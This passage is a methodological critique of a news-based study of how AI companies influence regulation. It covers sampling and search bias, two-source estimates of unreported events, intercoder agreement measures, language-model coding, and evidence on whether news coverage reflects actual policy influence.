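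The search term "antitrust" probably affected the results as well. The team found companies disregarding or misinterpreting the rules mostly in four fields of law, and only antitrust had its own search term for headlines. A privacy case could enter the sample if its headline named Google or mentioned a regulator, but an antitrust case could also enter if its headline contained the word "antitrust".

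Research on protest suggests that the method used to search for coverage greatly affects which events are found. *The Effect of New York Times Event Coding Techniques* (2016) found that coding the newspaper's full stories on civil rights protests identified a wider range of events than working from its index. Maney and Oliver tried three methods on one month of events in one city: reading the papers, searching for general words such as "protest", and searching for the names and places in police records. Each method found coverage that the other two had missed. Journalists sometimes described a protest without using any of the usual words, and searches for "rally" also returned basketball reports. When several assistants searched for the same events, they agreed on whether any coverage existed for only 63% to 90% of the events that at least one of them had found.

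The search windows also miss relevant articles. Maney and Oliver found that coverage clusters in the days around an event, but a significant part of it appears weeks or months earlier or later. Coverage of lobbying is probably delayed even longer, because evidence often emerges only when someone obtains the documents. For example, Corporate Europe Observatory published a report in March 2024 on how start-ups and large tech companies had worked together to weaken the EU's AI Act. The study's first window closed in February 2024 and its second opened in April, so the search would have missed any Reuters article about the report published in March.

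Sampling news from around summits also overrepresents the tactics that companies use at summits. Chief executives give speeches there, ministers announce investments and both tell reporters what they think of regulation. Coders can record such remarks as hype, public campaigns or governments adopting industry framing. A sample from the weeks when officials were drafting technical standards might have produced a different ranking.

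### Explaining the gap in lobbying

Lobbying appeared in 10 of the 25 articles in DS1, which the experts collected themselves, and in 2 of the 75 Reuters articles in DS2. This difference is very unlikely to be due to chance. If the 12 lobbying articles were distributed at random among the 100 articles, ten or more would land in DS1 about once in 110,000 tries.

Lobbying was 15 times as common in DS1 as in DS2, and the revolving door was four to five times as common. DS1's articles contained only about 1.4 times as many mechanisms each as the Reuters articles did, far too few to explain the lobbying gap. Whatever caused that gap affected lobbying far more than most other tactics.

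One likely cause is the way the experts collected DS1. They were looking for stories about regulation and capture, so they probably tended to keep stories about lobbying. If so, the 40% mainly reflects what the experts thought worth sharing. It is weak evidence about the news in general, and even weaker evidence about what companies do.

The other likely cause is that few stories about lobbying reached DS2. Companies lobby every week, so a wire service looking for new developments has little reason to report it, and the title filter would have removed some of the stories that Reuters did publish. Birhane and colleagues themselves cite a report that the EU's technology bills, including those on AI, attract more corporate lobbying than any others. If that is right, DS2 missed most of the lobbying, because it covers the final negotiations on the AI Act but contains only two articles on lobbying.

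The coding may also have contributed, because the team revised the taxonomy between the two rounds and the distinction between lobbying and private meetings is subtle. If coders had moved cases from lobbying to private meetings, private meetings should be noticeably more common in DS2 than in DS1.

A few more searches would help separate these explanations. The team could add "lobby*" to the title terms and count how many more Reuters articles enter the pool. A large increase would suggest that the filter caused the gap. If the increase were small, they could search the full text of Reuters stories from the same periods to see whether articles on other topics mention lobbying. They could also list the outlets behind the ten DS1 articles on lobbying. If most were investigative sites or campaign groups, the choice of Reuters would explain much of the gap.

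### Whether early 2025 was different

The Reuters articles contained about two mechanisms each in the first two periods and about three in early 2025. A reported total is the true total multiplied by the detection rate, so this 50% rise could come from companies doing 50% more, reporters detecting a 50% larger share, or a mixture of the two.

There is reason to think something real changed. Donald Trump returned to the presidency in January 2025, and Elon Musk, who owns an AI company, took a prominent role in cutting the federal government. An article about Musk in that period could easily contain several mechanisms, such as a conflict of interest and a claim that AI should replace officials. But "musk" is also one of the 17 title search terms. It brought in business stories in 2023 and stories about government in 2025, so Musk's move into government could raise the average even if other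 AI companies behaved no differently.

Search results per month also roughly doubled between the second and third periods. Both periods lasted three months. The team sized each sample in proportion to that period's search results, and the sample grew from 16 articles to 33. Interest in AI may have grown that quickly, but an aggregator that favours recent news would also return more results for the latest period.

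Heavy coverage of an issue can change which events get reported. McCarthy and colleagues found that protests were more likely to be covered when their issue was getting more media attention, and that this effect grew stronger for television between 1982 and 1991. If AI policy works the same way, a remark about red tape that reporters would have ignored in 2023 could have become a story during the Paris summit. However, Ortiz and colleagues describe evidence that newspapers report a smaller share of events when there is a lot of other news.

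To distinguish a change in events from a change in reporting, a researcher needs one type of event with an independent record in every period, such as the meetings that ministers publish. If Reuters reported 4% of ministers' meetings with AI companies in 2023 and 6% in 2025, the number of reported meetings would have risen by 50% even if the actual number had stayed the same.

### Estimating what nobody reported

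A researcher who has two incomplete lists of the same events can sometimes estimate how many events are missing from both. Ecologists use this arithmetic to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. Let n₁ be the number of events in the news, n₂ the number in a register and m the number that appear in both. The estimated total is:

N = n₁ × n₂ / m

Suppose the news covered 20 meetings between AI companies and officials, a register lists 60, and 12 meetings are in both. The news therefore covered 12 of the 60 registered meetings, or 20%. If the registered meetings are typical of all meetings, the news also covered about 20% of the total, so there were about 100 meetings. The formula gives the same answer: 20 × 60 / 12 = 100.

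| | In the register | Not in the register | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the news | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Not in the news | 48 | 32 (estimated) | 80 (estimated) |
| Total | 60 | 40 (estimated) | 100 (estimated) |

The two lists together contain 68 different meetings, so the method estimates that 32 others appear in neither. Comparisons of newspapers with police records use the first half of this calculation. For example, Oliver and Myers report that local papers covered 32% of the events in police records, which is m divided by n₂. This is the detection rate for events that the police recorded, and it applies to events they did not record only if those events are similar.

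The calculation assumes that the two lists are independent, so that a meeting in the register is no more or less likely than any other to reach the news. Real lists often break this assumption, because formal meetings with large companies are more likely to reach both. Suppose there are 75 formal meetings and 500 informal ones. The register records 60 of the formal meetings (80%) and none of the informal ones. The news reports 15 of the formal meetings (20%) and 5 of the informal ones (1%). The news total is 20 and the overlap is 12, as before. The formula still gives 100 meetings, but the true number is 575, and the news reported about 3% of them.

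The lists can also depend on each other directly. If reporters search the register for stories and cover five more meetings they find there, the news total rises to 25 and the overlap to 17. The estimated total falls from 100 to 88, although the number of meetings has not changed. Maney and Oliver describe records that turned out to depend on the news. Most congressional records of racial conflict in the United States came from newspaper stories, and a chronology of terrorism that researchers had used to check news coverage relied partly on newspapers.

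Independence can fail in the opposite direction if journalists concentrate on meetings that companies left out of the register, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. Missed matches also raise the estimate. If a researcher recognises only 8 of the 12 shared meetings, it rises from 100 to 150. This is a serious risk, as Maney and Oliver found that police and newspapers described the same events in such different words that simple matching did not work.

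Police records, which these researchers treated as the fuller list, also had gaps. In Washington, the National Park Service did not require permits for gatherings of fewer than 25 people. Lobbying registers have similar thresholds and exemptions. The two-source estimate is most useful for a narrow class of events, such as formal meetings with ministers, where every event should be able to appear in both lists. For a broad category such as "influence activity", the estimate will usually be too low because some tactics cannot appear in the register.

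### When companies shape the news

Newsroom habits and researchers' choices cause errors, but companies can also affect detection rates themselves. Journalists covering AI quote companies far more than civil society. In the 2024 analysis of the *New York Times* that Birhane and colleagues cite, industry insiders also tended to appear as experts and civil society representatives as sceptics.

Whom journalists quote affects what a coder can find in their articles. Smith and colleagues found that protest reports that relied on government or expert sources tended to favour the authorities. If journalists covering Tarnwick's audit bill mostly call the company, their articles will contain many of its arguments but few accounts of its private conversations, which its critics would be more likely to raise. A coder would then record many narratives and few instances of lobbying. The study's most common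 category was epistemic and discourse influence, and journalists' choice of sources could explain part of its prominence.

Coverage of AI also varies with the outlet's politics and country. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined articles from six countries. Right-leaning US outlets most often covered malicious use of AI, while left-leaning ones focused on socioeconomic and environmental risks. Outlets in Israel and India devoted a much smaller share of their coverage to socioeconomic and environmental risks than those in the other four countries. The study did not examine corporate tactics, but a researcher who ranks tactics by how often they appear in the news should expect the ranking to change with the outlets sampled.

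Media capture, in which owners, funders, advertisers or sources shape what news organisations report, is the strongest form of this problem. Birhane and colleagues list several ways tech companies could do this, including owning outlets, funding journalism and controlling the platforms that carry news to readers. The evidence on ownership is fairly strong, though it concerns owners in general. Carragher and Carley cite a review of 56 studies, of which 33 found strong ownership influence, 13 found weak influence and seven found no systematic relationship. In their own data, newly acquired outlets lost editorial independence sooner than similar outlets that had not changed hands. However, their method measures how closely outlets' choices match, so it does not show whether an owner ever suppressed a story about its own business.

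If companies can influence the press, the number of news reports about their influence may fall as that influence grows. Suppose AI companies use 100 tactics in one country, and reporters there detect 10% of them. In another country the companies use 200 tactics, but reporters detect only 4% because newspapers have friendly owners and depend on company sources. Newspapers would then report 10 tactics in the first country and 8 in the second, so ranking the countries by these counts would put them in the wrong order.

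If researchers treat a high count of news stories as evidence of influence and a low count as evidence that companies have silenced the press, no count could suggest that companies lack influence. To avoid this, researchers need separate evidence that the press depends on these companies, such as ownership or funding records, and should decide before counting how that dependence would change the expected numbers.

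### What reporters find that registers miss

One argument for news-based measures is that investigative journalists find things that no official record contains. Lobbying registers list the contacts that companies have to declare, so they omit bribes, threats against whistleblowers and misleading studies. In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, Allaham and colleagues point out that journalists, unlike companies reporting on themselves, are structurally independent and can uncover harms that conflict with corporate goals. They give the example of the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which investigative reporting helped expose the harm an algorithmic system had done to families.

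The reply holds for identifying which tactics exist. For some mechanisms in the taxonomy, including retaliation and bribery, journalism may be the best public source. But the reply is a weaker defence of this count, because all 75 articles in the sample came from Reuters. The sample could not include anything published by Lighthouse Reports, 404 Media or Bellingcat, which Birhane and colleagues name as examples of the independent investigative journalism they recommend as a way to resist capture.

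Investigations also make counts of reported meetings harder to interpret. If someone leaks Tarnwick's emails and a newspaper uses them to reveal 40 private meetings, the company will appear to have lobbied far more than rivals whose emails haven't leaked. If the newspaper publishes everything in one month, a chart of reported meetings will show a surge in that month, even if the meetings took place over five years. Researchers can reduce this timing problem by recording when each meeting took place as well as when the story appeared.

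Investigative stories are especially useful alongside an official register. In the two-source example, eight of the 20 meetings in the news were missing from the register. A researcher could check whether the companies in those eight meetings had broken the rules, used an exemption or met an official the register did not cover.

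## Whether two readers code the same article the same way

Someone has to read the articles that the searches and filters produce and decide which mechanisms each one contains. A second careful reader might decide differently.

Birhane and colleagues report that, before any discussion, the two coders of each article chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 of the 100 articles. Their choices partly overlapped for another 44 and did not overlap for the remaining 35.

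Some of the 21 exact matches may be articles that both coders labeled "No capture", which was the final label for 11 articles. If both coders chose it from the start in all 11, they agreed exactly on the mechanisms in only 10 of the other 89 articles.

The coders often disagreed, but these figures are hard to compare with those of other studies because Birhane and colleagues do not report a chance-corrected coefficient. Such coefficients are the usual kind of measure, and they account for the agreement that two coders would reach by luck.

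### Comparing sets of labels

Most of the common agreement coefficients were designed for coders who give each item one label. Menzner and Leidner (2026) explain in *Multi-Label Agreement* that when an item can have several labels, researchers must also decide how to compare the sets of labels and whether to count it as agreement when both coders leave out a label.

Suppose two coders read an article in which Tarnwick, the invented maker of hiring software, attacks the audit bill. One records "Lobbying" and "Playing victim". The other records "Lobbying" and "Public facing campaign". If only exact matches count, they get no credit, although they agree about the lobbying. If a researcher treats the 27 mechanisms as 27 yes-or-no questions, the coders gave the same answer to 25 of them, or 93%. That figure is too high, because most of the agreement concerns mechanisms such as bribery that neither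 coder had any reason to consider. If they had picked two mechanisms each and shared none, they would still have agreed on 23 of the 27, or 85%.

Menzner and Leidner describe three annotators who labelled bias in sentences from news articles using a list of 31 types. For one sentence, the first annotator chose two types and the second chose three different ones. They still agreed on 26 of the 31 yes-or-no decisions, or 84%, because neither chose any of the other 26 types. Adding irrelevant types to the list would raise that figure without making the annotators more reliable.

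A measure that ignores joint omissions suits this kind of coding better. The simplest is overlap, also known as the Jaccard index:

overlap = labels that both coders used / all labels that either coder used

The two Tarnwick coders shared one label and used three between them, so their overlap is 1/3.

The published figures imply that the average overlap in the 100-article study is between 0.21 and 0.65. The 21 exact matches score 1 each, the 35 articles with nothing in common score 0, and each of the 44 partial matches scores more than 0 and less than 1. If the typical partial match was one shared label out of three, as with Tarnwick, the average is 0.21 + 0.44 × 1/3, or about 0.36. If it was two out of three, the average is about 0.50. Partial matches much closer than that were probably rare, because the final sets contained only two or three mechanisms on average.

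### Allowing for luck

Overlap does not allow for luck. Two coders who tick a very common label at random will sometimes tick it for the same article. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by estimating how often the coders would agree if each kept ticking the label as often as before but paid no attention to the article:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 when coders agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more often than chance would predict. This correction for chance matters most for rare labels.

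| | Coder B: yes | Coder B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: yes | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| Coder A: no | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The two coders agree on 90 of the 100 articles. But each says yes 10% of the time, so by chance both would say yes to 1% of articles (0.1 × 0.1) and no to 81% (0.9 × 0.9), for a chance agreement of 82%. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.44. If both coders had said yes to 45 articles and no to 45, and disagreed on the other 10, raw agreement would still be 90% but kappa would be 0.80.

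With a kappa of 0.44, the count of revolving doors depends on how a researcher combines the two coders' results. Counting only the cases both coders found gives 5, using either coder alone gives 10, and counting every case that at least one coder found gives 15.

Krippendorff's alpha works from disagreement instead. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, defines it in general form as

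alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

For the revolving door example, alpha is 0.45, almost the same as kappa. Alpha's advantage is that it can handle more than two coders and missing answers, and researchers can choose how to measure the distance between two answers. For sets of labels, the distance can be 1 minus the overlap. MASI, another common choice, also penalises partial matches, more heavily when neither coder's set contains the other's.

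With either distance, alpha for the 100-article study cannot exceed the average overlap, which is below 0.65 according to the published figures. This is because expected disagreement is at most 1, so dividing observed disagreement by it cannot reduce it. If the average overlap is about 0.36, alpha is at most about 0.36.

Researchers often treat 0.8 as the standard for reliable coding and accept values between 0.67 and 0.8 with caution. By that convention, the first round of coding falls short even if every partial match was nearly perfect.

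*A framework for annotating and modelling intentions behind metaphor use* (2024) cites Artstein and Poesio, who doubt that one conventional cut-off for agreement suits every purpose and consider 0.7 a more reasonable goal for difficult judgements about meaning. Two coders in the 2024 study recorded why writers had used metaphors, choosing one or more intentions for each, and reached an alpha of 0.77 using MASI on the 301 metaphors that neither had set aside. Judging why a writer used a metaphor seems at least as subjective as finding lobbying in a Reuters report, so low agreement isn't inevitable when coders interpret texts and may choose several labels.

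Other critics object to kappa itself, because it can be low when raw agreement is high and the label is rare. For the revolving door table, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently, gives 0.88, and a coefficient that fixes chance agreement at one half gives 0.80. Agreement on the same 100 pairs of answers can therefore look poor or excellent, depending on the formula. Menzner and Leidner do not think any one formula is always right. They advise researchers to choose their main coefficient in advance and to also report raw agreement, the frequency of each label and at least one alternative coefficient. *Auto-Features* (2026), a study in which annotators matched descriptions of cars to a catalogue of features, similarly defines four measures of agreement, from exact match to alpha with MASI.

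Birhane and colleagues could still calculate kappa for each mechanism, because their template keeps each coder's original choices. This would show which mechanisms coders disagreed on most. Kappa would probably vary a lot. For example, coders may find it easier to agree that an official joined a company than that a company hyped its technology.

### What discussion repairs and what it hides

Birhane and colleagues used consensus annotation, in which coders work alone and then resolve their differences together. The coders in each pair first discussed disagreements live, to make sure they understood the labels the same way. Later, one coder raised cases in writing, and the other proposed changes or accepted the labels.

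They sort the disagreements into three kinds: simple mistakes, different interpretations of the same evidence, and misunderstandings of the definitions. Discussion works well for simple mistakes. If one coder overlooked a sentence near the end of a long article, the other can point to it, and the corrected label is better than either coder's first attempt.

Misunderstandings are harder to fix. One article described a partnership between the French AI company Mistral and Helsing, a German defence start-up, as Mistral's attempt to build closer ties with the German government. One coder labelled it "Economic coercion of government" and the other did not. The team then decided that this mechanism covers only explicit threats, and removed the label from the article.

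This was a sensible decision, since a business partnership is not a threat. But the published definition refers to the use of potential economic advantage or disadvantage "as a threat" and does not require the threat to be explicit. Suppose Tarnwick's chief executive says that the audit bill would "make it harder to justify" a new office in the capital. An outsider could reasonably record this as economic coercion under the definition, while a coder who remembered the Mistral discussion might not. The discussion improved the team's labels, but nobody else can apply the resulting rule unless it is in the codebook.

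The two coders disagreed on how to code two cases about alleged breaches of copyright and privacy law. Both recorded "Disregard existing laws", but only one added "Misinterpret laws", because the company had publicly insisted that it was acting legally. Both readings are defensible, and the team's agreement on one does not make the other wrong. The choice does affect the total, because most companies that face such accusations deny them, and a coder who treats every denial as a misinterpretation will record two instances where another records one. Menzner and Leidner point out that disagreement in subjective tasks may reflect genuine differences in interpretation, which can be worth keeping as data.

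I estimate that more than a quarter of the 249 mechanism instances in the final count depended on discussion between the coders. In 35 articles, the coders had no mechanism in common at first. At most 11 of these can have ended up as "No capture". In each of the other 24 or more, every final label was missing from at least one coder's initial coding. If these articles contain about 2.8 mechanisms each, the average for articles with any, they account for about 67 instances. The 44 partial matches probably add more.

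Some of those labels must correct real oversights, but the share is unknown because Birhane and colleagues do not report how many disagreements were of each kind. Requiring both coders to accept the evidence should also have removed many weak cases. Consensus coding is therefore a reasonable way to collect well-supported examples of each mechanism, but a poor way to measure how often each one appears, because another pair of coders might discuss the same articles and arrive at different totals.

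Krippendorff argues that the reliability that matters is replicability, meaning that different coders can apply the same instructions to the same material and get the same result. Testing this requires coders to work independently, without discussing the task. The team's coders worked independently in the first round, but they settled their differences before producing the final labels, so those labels cannot be used to test replicability.

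The coders also belonged to the team that created the taxonomy, so after months of discussion they shared an understanding of each mechanism that went beyond its written definition. Outsiders would lack this and might agree with each other even less than the original coders did. But the team was still revising the definitions while it coded, so outsiders with a finished codebook might do better. People who have spent months collecting examples of capture may also tend to see it in ambiguous articles, so two such coders could agree with each other while both applying labels too readily.

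A fairly easy test would address these concerns. About a hundred Reuters articles passed the team's title check but were not in the sample. Two people who did not help design the taxonomy could independently code the same 50 of these articles, using only the published definitions and, ideally, without knowing the study's results. Their agreement on each mechanism would show which labels other researchers can safely count.

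### Whether the labels describe influence over policy

Even if coders agree perfectly, a label may not refer to influence. Fewer than half of the 27 definitions mention a public official, a government or an effort to oppose a policy. The rest describe conduct that may affect policy but often has another purpose.

Law-breaking is the most important case. A company that copies books to train a model without paying the authors may break copyright law, but its aim is to get training data, and the statute does not change. The same is true of an antitrust case about how a company treats its competitors. If influence means making a difference to policy, neither counts as influence unless the conduct changes the law or its enforcement.

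Birhane and colleagues argue for including such cases because repeated violations could put the industry beyond regulators' reach. The argument is serious, since a law that nobody enforces gives the public little protection, and a company that breaks it often enough may persuade legislators to change it. Court rulings can also make policy. If a judge accepts a company's argument that copyright law permits training on books, the decision can bind later cases, and the company has helped to shape the rule.

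But these arguments concern what happens after the violation. A coder would need to know whether regulators gave up or the court changed the rule, and an article about a new lawsuit cannot contain that information. It usually reports an accusation, which may turn out to be false. "Misinterpret laws" is especially difficult because coders have to decide that a company's reading of the law is wrong, sometimes before any court has ruled. For example, the team judged that a "consent or pay" model, in which users either accept the processing of their personal data or pay for the service, misconstrued the law to mimic compliance.

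"Hyping technologies" is defined as promoting capabilities on the basis of speculation, without empirical evidence or conceptual rigour. If Tarnwick's chief executive tells investors that its software will soon predict which applicants will stay for ten years, the claim may be hype, but it is aimed at investors, not the people who wrote the audit bill. Coders also have to judge what the technology can do, and a forecast that looked speculative when the article appeared may later come true.

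"Playing victim" is closer to policy, since it covers industry representatives who complain that they have been subject to unfair rules. But almost any company that objects to a rule thinks it is unfair. The label's name implies that the complaint is insincere or exaggerated, though the definition doesn't require coders to establish this. The label also overlaps with others, since a coder could add "Public facing campaign" if the chief executive makes the complaint on television and "Lobbying" if it reaches a regulator directly.

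A very narrow definition would miss real influence, because companies do influence policy by changing public opinion, and exaggerated claims about AI may persuade ministers that strict rules would cost their country a great deal. The team also kept only articles about AI regulation, so the hype they coded appeared in a relevant context. Adding a field for the target of the conduct, such as officials, courts, the public or investors, would be better than deleting the broad labels. Researchers could then publish the ranking with and without conduct that had no evident connection to a policy decision.

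### The ranking without law-breaking

Birhane and colleagues' public summary presents narrative capture and elusion of law as the two most common patterns. They publish the count for each mechanism only in a chart, but the numbers in their text are enough to estimate roughly how much this ranking depends on the decision to include law-breaking.

"Disregard existing laws" and "Misinterpret laws" together probably account for 31 instances. Removing them would lower the total from 249 to 218, and epistemic and discourse influence would almost certainly still rank first. It appeared in 55 articles, so it has at least 55 instances, and its minimum share would rise from 22% to 25%.

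Second place is less certain. Elusion of law would keep only its four other mechanisms, such as relocation and bribery, whose counts the text does not give. Direct influence on policy would have at least 12 instances, one for each article with lobbying, and conflicting involvement has at least ten from the revolving door alone, so either could move up to second. But most of the lobbying cases come from the 25 articles that the experts chose. In the Reuters sample, which has only two articles with lobbying, almost any category could come second.

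The recalculation can't go further because the text gives no counts for "Hyping technologies" or "Playing victim". Removing them as well would reduce the lead of epistemic and discourse influence, and could conceivably end it. The ranking therefore depends on decisions about what to include, and the published categories don't directly show how often companies try to change AI policy.

### When a language model does the coding

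A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, can apply the same instructions to thousands of articles, so researchers could code every Reuters story about AI regulation instead of 75. Two studies from late 2026 show what such coding can and cannot do.

Batzdorfer and Santagiustina (2026), in *Reproducibility is not construct validity*, had a language model, Qwen3.5, score 857 submissions to the European Commission's consultation on what became the AI Act. It scored each text from 0 to 5 for concern about safety, concern about rights, and emphasis on explainability (being able to understand how an AI system reaches its results). The researchers ran the model five times. For 348 of the submissions, the respondents had also answered survey questions on these subjects, so the researchers could compare the model's scores with their survey answers.

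The model's five runs gave nearly identical scores, with intraclass correlations (a measure of consistency, where 1 is perfect) above 0.99. But the scores barely matched the survey answers, with correlations of 0.03 for safety, 0.18 for rights and 0.10 for explainability. The model's score for rights correlated almost as strongly with respondents' answers about explainability as with their answers about rights, which suggests that the score reflected general concern about AI more than any particular concern.

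Part of the gap arose because the instructions asked the model to judge whether a text discussed safety risks, while the survey asked how concerned the respondent was. An organisation can discuss safety at length just because the consultation asks about it. The researchers rewrote the instructions to ask the model to predict survey answers and added examples, but the correlations were still only between 0.05 and 0.16.

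The gap between the texts and the survey varied by type of respondent. Business associations expressed more concern in their submissions than in their survey answers, by about one unit on the study's standardised scale. Public authorities expressed less, by 0.7, though there were only 15 of them. Batzdorfer and Santagiustina do not conclude that businesses were being strategic, since differences in genre or in how respondents understood the questions could have the same effect. Nor do they treat the survey as the truth. Still, even when people or machines code companies' public statements consistently, the results may be a poor guide to the views those companies report elsewhere.

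Five runs of one model should not be treated as five independent coders, because they are like one person coding the same texts five times. The runs can agree almost perfectly by all making the same mistake.

Conway, Hall and colleagues (2026) did compare a model with people in *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the U.S.*, using material closer to that of the 100-article study. They collected Reuters, Associated Press and Agence France-Presse stories, along with corporate press releases, on 836 large American companies from 2008 to 2025. After grouping reports of the same event, they had about 52,000 texts. Using OpenAI models, they found 9,917 cases in these texts in which a company publicly took a side on one of nine partisan issues, such as climate change or abortion.

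Two researchers separately labelled 545 articles about three companies to develop the first set of instructions, and agreed after discussion that 45 described a stance. The version of the instructions they chose found 41 of the 45 but also flagged 54 articles that did not describe one. They accepted the extra articles because a second set of instructions would remove many of them, and no later step could recover a stance missed in the first.

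Conway and colleagues compared the model with the two human coders, question by question. On whether the company was a main actor, the human coders agreed with each other on 79% of articles, and the model agreed with one on 78% and the other on 72%. On whether the article was mainly about the topic, the human coders agreed on 82%, and the model agreed with one on 81% and the other on 79%. They conclude that the model is a reliable substitute for human labelling.

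These percentages are not corrected for chance agreement, though, and the correction matters for one of them. The model agreed with the human coders about 95% of the time on whether the company supported or opposed the liberal side of an issue, but it answered "support" for every article in the test. Its kappa, which corrects for chance, is therefore zero, because always answering "support" would match the human coders just as often by chance. The model did identify some conservative stances in the full dataset, but the test contained too few of them to show how accurately it does so.

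Conway and colleagues also read 200 entries from the finished dataset and judged that seven, or 3.5%, were not real stances. To check for missing stances, they asked ChatGPT for 35 prominent corporate stances and found 32 of them in their data. This check may be too optimistic, because famous stances are probably easier to detect than obscure ones. They found only 19 of 33 relevant events from a list that other researchers had compiled by hand. All 14 missing events were joint statements by several companies, where the news database had not tagged every company involved.

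That weakness would matter for AI policy, where companies often act through open letters and trade associations. The model could apply its instructions perfectly and still never be given the article under the right company's name. Overall, Conway and colleagues estimate that their data miss about 9% of stances.

Switching model versions can also change the results. OpenAI withdrew the version that the researchers had used to develop their first instructions. Given the same task and the same articles about the three test companies, its replacement flagged 119 articles, compared with 95 before. Researchers who count corporate tactics over several years would need to recode the earlier articles whenever they switch models, or an apparent rise in lobbying might come from the new model.

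Conway and colleagues told the model to record a business reason for a company's stance only if the article stated one, and never to infer it. This rule would be useful for human coders too, and a similar one would have settled the Mistral case before anyone coded it. They also tried asking whether a stance was likely to have a large impact, for example on employees or consumers, but dropped the question because the model agreed with the human coders much less often than the human coders agreed with each other.

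## Why being in the news is not the same as changing policy

Even if reporters caught every attempt to sway a decision and coders labelled each one correctly, readers would know everything Tarnwick did about the audit bill but not whether any of it changed the bill.

The fact that a company tried to influence a policy doesn't show that it succeeded. The tactic may have had no effect, as when Tarnwick sent forty letters to a committee that had already decided. Or officials may have agreed with the company from the start, like the finance ministry that wanted fewer audits for budget reasons.

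Companies sometimes lobby against each other. If twelve articles report that Tarnwick lobbied for fewer audits and twelve report that audit firms lobbied for more, a tally shows 24 instances of corporate lobbying, but the two campaigns may have cancelled each other out. Companies may also start lobbying separately after their industry has lost. *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (Culpepper, 2021) describes Scott James's analysis of British banking reform after the financial crisis. Once it was clear that the government would impose harsh structural changes, the large banks stopped defending their common interests and each fought for itself. Their separate campaigns could easily have generated more stories than one joint campaign, even though the banks had by then lost the main argument.

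A company may also attract coverage because it is losing a policy fight. It has little reason to call a reporter if it expects to win in private, but if it expects to lose, it may buy advertisements and give interviews, and its opponents will publicise the fight too.

In that case, coverage can be evidence against success. Suppose companies run 100 campaigns against AI rules and 30 of them work. Reporters cover 10% of the campaigns that work, because officials settle most of those early and in private, and 30% of the campaigns that fail. The news then contains 3 successes and 21 failures. Only 12.5% of the reported campaigns worked, compared with 30% of all campaigns. The general rule is:

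odds of success, given coverage = odds of success overall × (coverage rate of successes / coverage rate of failures)

Here the overall odds of success are 30 to 70, and reporters cover successes at one third the rate of failures, so the odds that a reported campaign succeeded are 1 to 7. If reporters covered both at the same rate, a report that a company had lobbied would not change the odds that the lobbying worked.

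### The argument that companies win when few people are watching

The political scientist Culpepper's theory implies a ratio below 1 for large companies. In *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2012), a chapter of his book *Quiet Politics and Business Power*, he summarises his main finding as "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience is how much the public cares about an issue.

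He argues that voters follow only a few issues, and that politicians worry about voters on those. On the rest, politicians tend to defer to managers, who know the subject, and they often refer the details to expert committees on which companies are well represented. The book's main example is corporate takeover law, which most people ignore. Another chapter, *The Noisy Politics of Executive Pay* (2012), covers executive pay, a contrasting case because voters do care about it. Swiss voters later approved limits on executive pay that business had opposed.

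A company can also shape policy before there is anything to report. In 1962 the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz argued that power includes the ability to keep an issue off the agenda. If Tarnwick persuades the ministry never to draft an audit bill, there will be no committee, vote or news story. A news count would then give the company a score of zero, even though it had prevented the bill.

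Studies that start from published bills also miss this kind of power. In *Interest group success in the European Union*, Dür, Bernhagen and Marshall (2015) acknowledge that their data begin only once the European Commission has made a proposal. Citing Bachrach and Baratz, they concede that business may be quite successful at keeping issues from reaching that stage.

Within those limits, Dür and colleagues' results support Culpepper. The researchers recorded the positions of 1,043 companies, associations and other non-state actors on 112 disputed issues in 70 EU proposals from 2008 to 2010. Business did worse than citizen groups overall, and its losses grew with the level of conflict. They explain that most EU proposals add regulation, so companies are usually defending existing rules against a Commission that wants to change them. When few groups take part, companies can limit their losses.

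Their measure compares the final law with what would have applied without any new law, not with the law that would have passed if business had stayed silent, so, as they say, it records success rather than influence.

Stevens and De Bruycker (2020), in *How wealthy lobby groups benefit from a silent media*, tried to measure influence more directly by surveying 183 lobbyists who had been active on 41 EU policy issues in 2017 and 2018. They counted a group as influential on an issue if it described itself that way and at least one other group agreed. They used a regression model to estimate how the chance of being influential varied with staff numbers and with news attention to the issue.

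| Staff | Chance of influence on quiet issues | Chance on issues prominent in the news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 25% |
| 50 | 70% | 7% |

A news count can therefore badly misjudge a large group's influence. On these estimates, a group with 50 staff that works on ten quiet issues and ten prominent ones would be influential on about seven of the quiet issues and fewer than one of the prominent ones. If newspapers ran two stories about its lobbying on each quiet issue and 40 on each prominent one, 400 of the 420 stories would concern the issues where it had least influence. For a group with one member of staff, however, news attention and influence rise together. A news-based measure might therefore work tolerably for small campaign groups but fail for the large companies that researchers most want to study.

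These percentages are the model's predictions, not counted shares of groups, and they are based on perceptions. Lobbyists may be repeating the common belief that big groups are powerful, which would inflate the 70%. It is harder to see how that belief could produce the 7%, since big groups have the same reputation on prominent issues.

Cause and effect could also run in either direction. Attention may weaken wealthy groups, as Culpepper's theory implies, or opponents who are already winning may attract attention. A count of news stories would be misleading in both cases.

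Some scholars reject Culpepper's account of business power. Torben Iversen and David Soskice argue that voters, not business lobbies, determine economic policy in advanced democracies. Jacob Hacker and Paul Pierson argue that concentrated wealth overwhelms its opponents. If Hacker and Pierson are right, business could win on prominent issues as well as quiet ones, and we could learn little about its influence from how much coverage an issue gets.

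Culpepper has also qualified his own argument. By 2021 he was writing that populist parties had made politics noisier and that companies had learned to fight more of their battles in public, sometimes successfully. When Swiss voters considered an inheritance tax, business associations called it a killer of small and medium-sized firms, and the press repeated the description, which helped turn opinion against the tax. He also notes that Danish unions benefit from quiet deals, so quietness doesn't help only business. Other scholars add that an issue's salience can change, so companies may be able to help keep an issue quiet.

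### Does appearing in the news help a lobby group?

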